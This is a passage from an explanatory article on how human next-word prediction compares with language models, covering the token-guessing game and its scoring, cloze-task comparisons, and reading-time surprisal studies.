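Drawing the alternatives from a model creates a new difficulty, because players can use what they know about the model. Suppose the two tokens on the screen are tea and milk. The person in the table gives tea a probability of 0.4 and milk 0.1, so going by the sentence alone, they should give tea 80%. But GPT-2 small generates milk here with a probability of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for tea, so the milk may well have come from the real text. The case where tea is real and milk is generated has a weight of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the opposite case has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A player who wants to be right should therefore give tea only 0.02/0.07, or 29%.

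Shlegeris and colleagues removed this incentive through the payoff. A player who gives x a probability of p earns g(x) · log p if x is the real token, and g(y) · log(1 − p) if y is. With tea as x and milk as y, the expected payoff is proportional to

0.02 × 0.5 × log p + 0.05 × 0.05 × log(1 − p) = 0.01 log p + 0.0025 log(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.01/0.0125, or 80%, which is the answer the player would give from the sentence alone. The weights cancel out the effect of what the player knows about the model. The website also shifted and scaled the points so that an answer of 50% always earned zero.

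The rule works for players who understand it or follow the website's advice to imagine that the wrong token was picked at random from the whole vocabulary. Some players found the scoring confusing. One lost 400 points on one answer of 30% and thought it was a bug, but a researcher explained that such losses are normal when the model gives the right token a high probability. A cautious player who misunderstands the rule and thinks GPT-2 small imitates real text well might answer 50% every time, which the formula would convert into a belief that all 50,000 tokens are equally likely.

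### How much the perplexity estimate is worth

Fifty-four people played the second game. Nineteen completed a set of 40 questions and eleven completed a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons. In the 2022 analysis, people did worse than every model tested, including a two-layer model with 14 million parameters. The revised paper claims only that people are worse than GPT-2 small at judging how likely one token is compared with another. According to the forum post, the estimate of human perplexity is inconsistent with the range of 7 to 60 implied by Shannon's bounds, partly because the method may inflate the estimate.

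One known bias makes people's loss look too low, so it can't explain why they did badly. Suppose someone finds "juice" just as likely as "tea", while GPT-2 small gives tea 50% and juice only 0.5%. The weighted ratio for juice is then 100, which adds 0.5 to the true average. But ten draws will miss juice about 95% of the time, and the person's loss then comes out too low. The researchers measured this error on two models whose true loss they knew. With about 40 draws, it was at most 0.5 bits, in a case where the models' true losses differed by 1.3 bits. The human data had only about ten draws per prompt, so the error there could be larger.

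The eleven-step scale inflates human perplexity. Players couldn't enter a probability below 1%, so every wrong token keeps a ratio of at least 1/99, and over 50,000 tokens these ratios add up to about 505. With unlimited questions, even a player who was certain of every token would have a perplexity of about 500. Ten draws hide most of this error because they seldom include the very unlikely tokens. The scale and the small number of draws therefore distort the result in opposite directions, so the human perplexity shouldn't be quoted on its own.

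Shlegeris and colleagues made a more sensible comparison by rounding the models' answers to the same eleven steps that people had to use. When they rounded both sets of answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose a lot and the human perplexity hardly changed, presumably because people's answers weren't precise enough to lose much.

The researchers accept that the high human perplexity probably reflects poor calibration as well as poor prediction. Answers of 1% and 10% feel similar, but the odds they imply differ by a factor of eleven. One commenter scored 747 points on the set of 40 questions, against −55 for the two-layer model, 755 for GPT-2 small and 866 for a 24-layer model. This player reported that the hard part was deciding how confident to be, and lost the most points when trying to tell 1% from 10%. Another player scored 175 where the two-layer model scored 921.

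The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same probabilities, so that one person's answer can stand in for another's. When people differ in what they know, this assumption fails and the formula overestimates their average loss. Suppose one player gives the right token a probability of 80% and another gives it 10%. Their losses are 0.32 and 3.32 bits, or 1.82 on average. The formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, which amounts to averaging 1/0.8 and 1/0.1. That gives a shared probability of 18% and a loss of 2.49 bits. The researchers tested whether a few bad players caused the result by repeatedly leaving out a random half of the participants, and people still did worse than the models. But this check doesn't remove the error from pooling, since any random half still contains people who know different things.

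The sample is also small, with only 120 combinations of passage and right token, though the ranking stayed the same when restricted to the 84 in which the right token was a word. The second game shows that people are bad at estimating probabilities for pairs of tokens, but it is only weak evidence of how well they would predict if they could express their expectations another way. The first game is better evidence of that because players don't have to give probabilities.

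Nobody seems to have repeated either game on web text with more players or newer models. GPT-3 was four years old when Shlegeris and colleagues published the revised paper. Later models predict text better, so the gap in top-1 accuracy is presumably wider now.

### Where the figure of 12 came from

People sometimes compare a human perplexity of 12 with GPT-3's 20.5, which would make humans the better predictors. Shlegeris and colleagues trace this comparison to a presentation about GPT-3 by Steve Omohundro. They consider it a minor flaw that the two figures come from different datasets, because GPT-2's scores on those datasets are fairly close.

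The main problem is the human figure itself. It comes from a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, in which participants rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") rather than predicting words. For each of several language models with known perplexities, the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s, then fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to perplexity. They estimated human perplexity by extending the curve to the ratio for sentences written by people. The best model was a small network of an older type, so the curve had to reach far beyond the data, where the data barely constrain its shape.

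A better curve would not have helped much, because the method assumes that writing quality and prediction accuracy are related in people as they are in models. But GPT-2 writes worse than people and still predicts the podcast better than the average listener.

Another figure, a human perplexity of 1 to 2 on the LAMBADA test, comes from OpenAI, which cited no source. Shlegeris and colleagues suspect it was an educated guess. The test is to predict single words that a reader can work out from a broad context, so even a correct figure would be weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text.

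### Did the players get a fair test?

The forum post drew 60 comments, and in many of them readers dispute whether the games measure human prediction at all. The mildest objection is that the players had too little practice. The Go players who lost to AlphaGo had trained for years and were the best of a large population, whereas the token players had a few hours of practice at most. One commenter guesses that even the best human players would still do worse than GPT-3, but leaves open whether they would beat GPT-2. Another proposes having people practise for several days and plotting their accuracy against the time spent, which would be a simple way to test how much practice helps.

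A more radical objection is that the brain constantly predicts language, quickly and unconsciously, and that the games don't measure this ability. Players have to read a passage, reason about unfamiliar symbols and operate a website. The commenter who raised this objection compares testing people this way to connecting GPT-3 to a robot with a camera, asking the robot to play without any training, and concluding from its failure that GPT-3 can't predict text.

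There is good evidence for the first half of this objection, that the brain predicts words unprompted. Goldstein and colleagues also played their podcast to nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The patients weren't told to predict anything, but the recorded signals carried information about a coming word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. The recordings don't show, however, that the brain's predictions are any more accurate than the guesses people type.

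The commenter argues indirectly that because brains and models both acquire their language skills by learning to predict, and people were better than GPT-3 at writing and mathematics, people must be better at prediction too. Others replied that people may do mathematics by some means other than prediction, and the comparison with GPT-3 has become less convincing since 2022. The most plausible reply is that people may be excellent at predicting what matters to them, such as a speaker's point or mood, but poor at predicting which of several equivalent wordings comes next. Log loss depends on both kinds of prediction, so there may be no part of the brain that would beat GPT-3 on it.

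Reading behaviour offers some support for this. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as language models improve, their probabilities match human reading data better up to a point, and then worse. If the brain unconsciously predicted as well as the best models, we would expect the match to keep improving.

### Writing well and predicting well

Other commenters objected to the word "superhuman". One argued that a robot trained to play tennis by imitating people reaches human level when it plays as well as a person, not when it can predict a player's next muscle movement. By the same reasoning, a language model should count as human-level when judges can no longer tell its long texts from text written by people.

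The researchers answered that they wanted to compare people and models on the task the models are trained for. Prediction requires suitable probabilities for every possible continuation, while writing requires only one good continuation. Someone who always completes "She asked for a cup of" with "tea" never produces an odd sentence, but a predictor who did the same would give "coffee" and "water" a probability of zero and have an infinite log loss as soon as either appeared. A model trained on prediction has to use part of its capacity for details that no reader would notice in a finished text, so it can predict well and still write badly.

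The commenter then argued that a human expert is better at modelling whole articles, because the expert's article looks like something from the internet, whereas a model of 2022 would become incoherent after a few paragraphs and produce a text that no person would write. The reply was that the expert is good at producing one small part of what the internet contains. The log probability of an article is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a predictor that does better token by token also does better on the whole article. And if the test is to write exactly as people write, no model could ever do better than people, because they set the standard. Both sides have a point, but the commenter is judging whether a model's texts are plausible as human writing, while the reply is about how plausible human writing is according to the model, which is the only one of the two that log loss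 measures.

### What this means for people who study models

Shlegeris and colleagues are interested in the contest because it bears on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They conclude that people who examine a language model should expect it to have more knowledge of the text than they do. They connect this with the researcher Chris Olah's idea that models may become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because they form the clear concepts that people use, and harder again once they exceed it. In the forum discussion, the researchers add that even small models probably contain alien abstractions that people can't easily understand.

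The first conclusion holds up well. The dispute about the brain's hidden abilities hardly affects it, because an examiner studies a model by deliberate reasoning, which is what the games test. The claim about alien abstractions needs more evidence, because a model could win the token game with much more of the kinds of knowledge people already have, such as names, set phrases and the conventions of particular websites.

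The squirrel story shows why it is hard to sort tokens by hand into missing facts and open choices. Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, North Carolina, so "Hay" is probably the first piece of "Haywood". An examiner who doesn't know this would say that the sentence could continue with almost any organisation, while someone who does would find the next token fairly easy to guess. A researcher who sorts tokens by hand will misclassify such cases, and may then count a correct distinction by the model as an error.

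## Filling in the next word: how people and models spread their guesses

A researcher can ask a hundred people to continue the same sentence and see how far they agree, instead of sorting sentences by hand into missing facts and open choices. Psychologists call this the cloze task, which W. L. Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure readability. Taylor deleted words at random and reasoned that a text is more readable if readers can fill in the blanks, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. Later researchers usually remove the last word of a sentence, or stop a passage partway through, and count the answers. The share of people who supply a word is its cloze probability.

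In Shannon's game and the token game, the experimenter scores the player by comparing each guess with what the author wrote. The cloze task needs no right answer. Each person gives only one word, but the answers from a hundred people form a distribution over words, which researchers can compare with a model's probabilities for the same sentence.

### What people fear after hating bees

Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, recruited 309 people online to supply the missing last word of sentences 8 to 10 words long, and collected at least 100 usable answers for each sentence. The researchers asked for the first word that came to mind, not the most interesting one. After "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% typed "sour", and the entropy of the answers is 0.48 bits. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the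 entropy is 2.66 bits, about the same as if six words were equally likely.

The table below shows people's five most common answers to the bees sentence and the five next tokens that each of three pretrained models rated most likely. The Pythia columns come from *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026), and the GPT-2 column comes from *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024), an earlier study of the same sentences.

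| People | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hive (43%) | swarm | swarm | bee |
| swarm (19%) | bee | bee | swarm |
| bee (9%) | h | new | hive |
| nest (8%) | was | pest | black |
| wasp (6%) | colony | h | bad |

"H" and "was" are probably the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp", so the larger Pythia model makes much the same guesses as people, in a different order. "New", "black" and "bad" point to a difference in the task. People could see that one word would finish the sentence, but the models were given only the beginning. It could continue with "a new hive" or "a bad swarm", so the models had to give adjectives some probability.

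The human figures also depend on how one groups the responses. Peelle and colleagues list "beehive" (4%) separately from "hive". Merging the two lowers the entropy from 2.66 to about 2.5 bits, although people's expectations about the sentence have not changed.

### Three out of four people, one chance in four

Jacobs and Grobol compared people's answers for all 3,085 sentences with the predictions of Pythia, a family of pretrained models that learned from the same text and differ mainly in size. They tested seven sizes, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The best match was a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on a version of the Pile without repeated documents, whose probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who gave each word. The model assigned a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people gave. Its probabilities were closer to the human shares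 for words that everyone gave and for words that one person in a hundred gave.

The adjectives account for some of this shortfall, so Jacobs and Grobol repeated the analysis using only the words people had given, rescaling the model's probabilities for these words to add up to 1. They compared log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spreads out the small probabilities. The model still tended to give people's answers too little probability, except for the most popular ones, to which it may have given slightly too much. Because the model's rescaled probabilities and people's both add up to 1, the remaining differences are in how the probability is divided among these answers.

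The contrast between 75% and 25% also depends on sorting the words by their human share. When two measures agree only partly, items chosen for a very high value on one usually have a less extreme value on the other. If the researchers had instead picked words to which the model gives 75%, the human shares might well have been lower than 75% too. The contrast describes well how the model treats people's favourite words, but it doesn't show that the model's distributions are flatter than people's in general.

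Jacobs and Grobol scored each human answer by its first token only. About half of the answers are a single token in Pythia's vocabulary, and the distinct answers average 1.64 tokens each. For answers with more than one token, this method overestimates the model's probability, because the probability of a first token such as "h" includes every other word that starts with it. The method can therefore make a shortfall in the model's probabilities look smaller than it is, but it can't create one. It may still distort the correlation, since it inflates the scores only of words that the vocabulary splits.

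### What larger models do better

Larger models ranked people's answers in an order closer to the human ranking. Longer training also helped, but with diminishing returns, and the match declined slightly towards the end of training. Removing repeated documents from the training text usually improved the match, even for the largest models. Still, models' top answers often differed from people's. In the 2024 study, Pythia-160M ranked the top human answer first in only 28% of the sentences. GPT-2 matched people's top guess more often on the podcast used by Goldstein and colleagues, but running speech contains many easy words like "of" and "the", whereas the sentences in the 2024 study mostly end in content words.

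One explanation for the effect of size is that small models rely more on stock word sequences. To test it, Jacobs and Grobol counted sequences of up to five tokens in Wikipedia. Their 5-gram model scores a word by how often it followed the last four tokens. If it never did, the model uses the last three, with a penalty, and so on. The rank correlation between these scores and the language model's predictions was 0.57 for Pythia-70M and 0.44 for Pythia-2.8B. For people's answers, the correlation with the scores was only 0.18. As models grow, their predictions follow local word counts less closely and in this respect become more like people's, though the best model's correlation with the counts is still about as high as its correlation with people's answers.

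According to the abstract, larger models are also better aligned with people in meaning, but the evidence for this is thinner. In one analysis, two words counted as related if they appeared among the top answers to the same sentences. The pattern of relations among the models' answers resembled the human pattern, generally more closely for larger models. The other analysis used vectors that Pythia-2.8B computes for each answer in its sentence. For each word, it measured the overlap between the 20 nearest other words among the human answers and the 20 nearest among a model's. For "bee", the five nearest among the human answers are moth, mosquito, spider, bug and bird, and among Pythia-2.8B's they are moth, mosquito, insect, bug and spider.

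The average overlap was 48.7% for Pythia-70M and 49.8% for Pythia-2.8B, which is forty times larger. With fewer neighbours the overlap reached 66%, but size no longer made a significant difference. Some of the overlap arises because the same model supplied the vectors for both sides, which could also make models of different sizes look more alike than they are. The one-point improvement is too small to support the claim by itself.

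### Calibration to human uncertainty

*The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) reported that neural models give too little probability to the words people guess, especially content words. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) later measured the gap between the full human and model distributions.

They took their standard from Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. A model is calibrated to human uncertainty on a given text if the probability it gives each answer equals the share of people who would choose that answer. Ordinary calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, but this kind is defined for a single text, so measuring it requires many people's answers to the same text.

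Ilia and Aziz took the answers from *The Provo Corpus* (Luke and Christianson, 2017), which uses 55 short passages of news, popular science and fiction. Students read each passage one word at a time, with the instruction "Please type the word that you think will come next." They gave about 40 answers at each of some 2,700 positions. Unlike the bees sentences, the passages are real texts, and the blanks include function words.

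The distance measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If people's guesses are 50% tea, 25% coffee and 25% water, and a model gives 25%, 50% and 25%, the differences are 25, 25 and 0 percentage points, so the distance is 0.25. This is how much probability would have to move to make the two distributions equal. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common.

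To estimate probabilities for whole words, the researchers had each model continue the text many times and counted the first complete word. They took 1,000 samples per position from GPT-2 small and 40 from BLOOM, a pretrained model with 176 billion parameters. They also prompted ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), which has had post-training, for one word 40 times, and separately for a list of 40 words. For a human baseline, they randomly split the people into two groups and compared the groups.

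| Predictor | Distance from people | Calibration error, author's word | Calibration error, people's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other half of the people | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 small, sharpened | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| ChatGPT, 40 separate answers | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT, one list of 40 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

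The distance of 0.42 between two groups of people is mostly chance, because about twenty answers are a small sample. A model with exactly the right probabilities would do at least as well, since a larger sample is less noisy, so the extra 0.22 in GPT-2's distance is a real difference. To show how large it is, Ilia and Aziz replaced a growing share of GPT-2's distributions with human ones. They had to replace about 60% before the distances looked like those between people.

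BLOOM is more than a thousand times larger than GPT-2 small, but its guesses are barely closer to people's. Further training of GPT-2 on passages from the same collection didn't help either (0.66), so the mismatch with people isn't due to an unfamiliar kind of text. ChatGPT did worst, giving nearly the same word each time, as one might expect after post-training. The figure for the list is not very informative, because a list gives each word the same weight and so can't match people's answers when most of them choose the same word.

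GPT-2's predictions were closest to people's where the text left little choice, such as when a verb requires a certain preposition, and furthest where people disagreed most. Part of that pattern is inevitable, since twenty or forty answers spread over many words give a noisy estimate of the human distribution, and noise increases the measured distance. Grouping words by part of speech or similar meaning didn't close the gap, so the models aren't merely choosing different synonyms.

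### Why the usual calibration score misses this

The last two columns of the table give the expected calibration error. The calculation takes the most probable word from each distribution, groups these predictions by probability, and compares the average probability in each group with how often the predictions were right. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

When the author's word counts as the right answer, GPT-2 has a calibration error of only 0.02, lower than people's 0.11. The score uses only the top word's probability, so it doesn't measure how a model divides the rest. It also averages over many sentences, so a model can score well while being wrong about each one. The clearest case is the list of 40 words, which has the largest distance from people in the table but the smallest calibration error when people's favourite counts as the right answer. Each word on the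 list has a probability of about 2.5%, so being wrong nearly every time counts as good calibration.

Treating people's most common answer as the right one also penalises a model that matches people exactly, as Baan and colleagues point out. A model that reproduced the human answers to the bees sentence would give "hive" 43%. Because "hive" is the most common answer, the score would count it as right every time and compare the model's 43% with 100%, giving an error of 0.57. The human group in the table happens to have the same average error. Baan and colleagues found the same problem in a task where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The exact human shares had an error of 0.25, while an ordinary trained classifier had 0.14.

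This score is useless for measuring how well a language model agrees with people. But when the correct answer is the word the author wrote, the score tests whether the model's confidence in its top word fits the text, which also matters. GPT-2 passes that test even though it differs from people. Ilia and Aziz therefore go a little too far in concluding that researchers shouldn't rely on the score for language models.

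### Do earlier layers agree with people more?

A model might form human-like expectations in its middle layers and then change them before the output. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared the bees sentences and the rest of that collection with every layer of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's hidden state into probabilities with the matrix that the model normally applies only to the last layer's.

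The correlation with people's answers generally rose from layer to layer and was highest at the final layer in all three models, with Pythia reaching the best value, 0.45. At the first layer, words that many people supplied already tended to have higher probabilities than rare answers. After that, the probabilities of people's answers rose gradually in Pythia but changed abruptly just before the output in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Despite this difference, the final probabilities of Pythia and GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.92, far higher than either model's correlation with people's answers.

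By this method, no hidden layer is closer to people than the output is. But the logit lens can only read information that is already in the output's format. For example, one test passage describes Easter Island's ecosystem "suffering from the effects of" something. At an early layer of Pythia, the lens returns strings of brackets and dollar signs, and at the last layer it returns "the", "a", "climate" and "disease". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out, so its early layers yield ordinary words, whereas Pythia uses two separate matrices. The brackets don't show that Pythia's early layer lacks information about islands, because a probe trained on that layer might find information that the lens misses.

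### A favourite word or a random draw

A mismatch with people's answers doesn't necessarily mean that the models are wrong about language, because pretraining rewards a model for matching text, and people's answers may not match text. In *Cloze but no cigar* (2011), Smith and Levy ask what people do when they fill in a blank. Suppose a hundred people all expect tea with a probability of 50%, and coffee and water with 25% each. If each person draws a word at random according to these probabilities, about 50 will say tea, and the cloze probabilities will roughly match the expectations. If each person reports the most likely word, all 100 will say tea. A model that correctly gave tea 50% would then seem to give it far too little probability.

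To see how people's answers relate to text, Smith and Levy chose 300 four-word openings that occur hundreds or thousands of times in a trillion words from the web, so they could count what comes next. They then had 134 students continue the same openings.

| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| After a cup of | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
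| After a cup of | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| In the winter and | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| When she began to | cry | 2.5% | 19% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |

The correlation between the two was 0.52 on a logarithmic scale, and 0.59 with text from books. Pythia's probabilities match people's guesses about as well, though the materials and scales differ. Students preferred familiar words and words that other words in the sentence bring to mind, as "winter" brings to mind "fall".

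The students didn't all give the most likely word, however. Their answers were more spread out than the word frequencies in the text. Smith and Levy's statistical model describes this spread by raising each text frequency to the power 0.79 and rescaling, before accounting for any preference for particular words. This would turn frequencies of 50%, 25% and 25% into about 46%, 27% and 27%. If everyone shared the same expectations and named the most likely word, the exponent would be well above 1.

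People may still be naming their favourite word, with different people having different favourites. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang note that researchers usually make the unstated assumption that everyone draws from the same distribution. Researchers can't check this with only one answer per person. The 43% for "hive" could mean that each person has a 43% chance of saying it, or that 43% of people would always say it and the others never would. As with the fair coin and the fixed coin, a second draw would help, so researchers could ask the same people again after they have forgotten their first answer.

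Much of the gap between models and people seems to come from how people answer cloze tasks, which models don't learn from ordinary text. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) further trained models on the human answers to most of the Provo passages and tested them on the rest. GPT-2's distance from people fell from 0.61 to 0.55. For the post-trained model Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell from 0.81 to 0.50, close to the 0.44 between two groups of people. Training on the original passages had almost no effect on either model. For GPT-2, training on only the most common answer to each blank worked nearly as well (0.56) as training on all the answers.

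Still, Smith and Levy found that cloze probabilities predicted reading speed better than web frequencies did, so some of the biases in people's answers probably reflect what readers expect, not just the task.

### Disagreement is not the same as an open choice

The entropy of people's cloze answers only partly measures aleatoric uncertainty. People disagree about the next word both because some sentences allow several continuations and because they know different things. If a hundred people completed "The largest lake in Sweden is", many would presumably guess wrong, and their answers would have high entropy even though there is almost no aleatoric uncertainty about the next word.

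The experimental procedure also adds to the spread of people's guesses. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, a collection of answers to 619 German sentences, people who heard the sentences gave answers with 0.31 bits more entropy on average than people who read the same sentences.

Agreement can also mislead, because a sentence with many plausible continuations would look predictable if a hundred people shared the same favourite word. Small samples also miss rare continuations. A word with a true probability of 1% has a 67% chance of not appearing among 40 answers, and a 37% chance of not appearing among 100. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) give this low resolution as one reason why model probabilities predict reading times better than cloze probabilities do. The entropy of the answers can therefore be higher or lower than the aleatoric uncertainty of the text.

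Human disagreement is most useful for testing what a model knows when the sentence requires no special knowledge, like the one about the bees. A wide spread of answers to such a sentence is decent evidence that it can reasonably continue in several ways, even if the exact percentages mean little. For factual sentences, a researcher needs to know the answer independently. Frequent openings like Smith and Levy's allow another check, because counts from text show directly how often each continuation occurs.

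Training models to match people everywhere would make them less accurate on some questions. After Groot and colleagues trained Mistral on the varied human answers, it answered simple factual questions correctly less often, because varying the answers produces more errors when only one answer is right.

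## Reading times: where models predict words that people cannot

People read an expected word faster than an unexpected one, so researchers can measure prediction without asking anyone to guess. If none of a hundred people names a word in a cloze task, its cloze probability is zero, but researchers can still measure how long people take to read it.

In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, people read normally while a camera records where their eyes rest. First-pass duration is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they leave it. Go-past duration lasts until the eyes move to the right of the word, so it includes any rereading of earlier words.

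### Fitting surprisal to reading times

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gave it. Surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal. To test a model against readers, researchers first fit a regression that predicts reading times from properties such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much more probable the regression makes the observed times. A larger increase means the model matches the readers better.

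The regression chooses for itself how many milliseconds a bit is worth, so a model doesn't lose anything by being less surprised than people at every word in the same proportion. It loses when it is much less surprised at some words only. Here is an invented example, which leaves out the other properties:

| Word | Extra reading time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 20 ms | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
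| city | 60 ms | 6 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Tupelo | 120 ms | 12 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |

Model A fits the reading times perfectly at 10 milliseconds per bit, and model B does so at 20. Model C is the same as A except that it has learned one fact that makes "Tupelo" easier to predict. The best straight line for C predicts 47, 87 and 67 milliseconds, which is far too little for "Tupelo" and too much for the other two words.

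### Better predictors, worse matches

In early studies, mostly of small models, the models that predicted text better also fitted people's reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. It used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In all three model families, the smallest model fitted the reading data best on both datasets, and each larger one fitted worse.

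The two sets of studies turned out to cover different parts of one curve. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested copies of the Pythia models saved during training. The models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse the fit. Among even smaller models that Oh and Schuler trained themselves, extra capacity still improved the fit up to a point.

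Many of the test passages are available online, so larger models might have memorised them. To rule this out, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three models on text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with a test passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five datasets. When the researchers then trained the models on the test passages, the gap widened. The reversal therefore occurs without memorisation, though memorisation would exaggerate it.

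### Names, facts and stock phrases

Oh and Schuler's 2022 study also looked for the words that caused the misfit. Names contributed most, followed by various other nouns and adjectives. The regressions predicted reading times that were too short for these words, and the error was greater with larger models. The largest models' surprisal on the nouns and adjectives was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models'. For words like "might" and "could", surprisal was similar across model sizes, but the regressions with larger models predicted reading times that were too long.

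Most of the misfit comes from rare words. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) divided the words of four reading datasets into fifths by frequency and found that model size had the strongest effect in the rarest fifth. In Pythia, the larger models began to predict rare words better than the smaller ones after about four billion training tokens, soon after the fit to reading times had peaked.

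*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, a review by Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, illustrates the role of facts with the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Readers can expect "Tupelo" only if they learned the answer and still remember it. The review also uses a passage from the Provo Corpus in which the next word is "Carrington", the name of an astronomer. Llama 3's most probable words include the names of several astronomers, including Carrington, and the review contrasts these with the answers of 41 people.

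Oh and Linzen expect the same difference for stock phrases. Most readers can finish "spill the beans", but a model has probably stored far more such phrases than any one person, and from more dialects and styles. The Declaration of Independence is an extreme case, since a model may predict it almost word for word. They don't cite any reading-time experiment that directly tests this hypothesis about stock phrases.

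### Memory for training text and memory for the page

Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to two kinds of memory. Long-term memory is what a model retains from training. They estimate that an English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Short-term memory is access to the text so far. If a story mentions onions again after thousands of words, a model can still use attention to find the first mention, as long as it is within the context window.

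Models' poor fit to reading times on names is evidence that long-term memory plays a role, because a model can't work out Elvis's birthplace from the sentence. Data from specialist readers are further evidence. Some training on biology and physics textbooks improved models' fit to readers with that expertise, but too much made it worse, presumably because the models came to know more than the experts.

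The evidence on short-term memory comes from repeated text and from experiments that restrict a model's access to earlier words. Repetition improves models' predictions much more than people's. People read a text faster the second time, but the gain is smaller than it would be if they remembered the wording. Several studies improved models' fit to reading times by limiting their input to the last few words or by making attention favour recent words, though one study found that giving a model a memory that fades made the fit worse.

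Oh and colleagues, in their study of word frequency, come closest to separating the two kinds of memory. They took the rarest words and let the Pythia models see only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each. All the models predicted these words less well with less context, and the larger ones lost more, so part of their advantage came from words earlier in the text. The researchers attribute another part to stronger associations between neighbouring words, which a model has to learn in training. Predicting "Presley" after "Elvis", for example, needs only one word of context. Larger models therefore seem to have the advantage in both kinds of memory, although the two overlap somewhat, because a model also has to learn in training how to use a distant word.

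Oh and Linzen also suggest that models' short-term memory explains why they underestimate the difficulty of misleading sentences. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people first take the dog to be what the hiker found, and stumble at "was". A model may be able to keep track of both readings. The results in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) give reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The study tracked the eyes of 368 people reading such sentences and compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values from different models. Surprisal largely accounted for the extra time when readers' eyes went straight on, but none of the 409 sets did when readers went back and reread. Some of the delay is probably time spent repairing a misreading, which even a model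 with a human memory might not predict.

Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence preliminary and correlational. They propose an experiment in which people read sentences about real people and places, then fill out a questionnaire on whether they knew each fact. The experiment would test the role of knowledge much more directly than another comparison of model sizes.

### Do readers rely on simple word statistics?

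Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose a rival explanation that doesn't involve facts. They suggest that reading times mainly follow simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. They first point out that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word in the first pass, and that the brain needs over 100 of these to plan the next eye movement. By the time it starts planning, at most 450 milliseconds have passed since the eyes first landed on the previous word. The N400, the brain response that researchers associate with retrieving a word's meaning, occurs between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appears. Readers therefore have hardly any time to combine everything read so far into a detailed prediction.

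The data fit this account well. As the Pythia models train, their surprisals first become more like those calculated from counts of word pairs, then less like them. Across models and stages of training, the closer this resemblance, the better the surprisals fit first-pass durations on the Provo passages (the correlation between resemblance and fit was 0.99). But the models also begin to do much better on rare words at around the stage when they move away from word-pair counts, so we can't tell from this correlation which change makes the fit worse.

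A study of Chinese shows that the word-count explanation is incomplete. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. They measured how similar each model's surprisals were to those from counts of three-word sequences. The figures below are for the largest model, from the peak of each measure to the end of training:

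| Text | Fall in correlation with three-word counts | Loss of fit to total reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 0.19 | 3% |
| News | 0.19 | 24% |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 0.32 | 85% |

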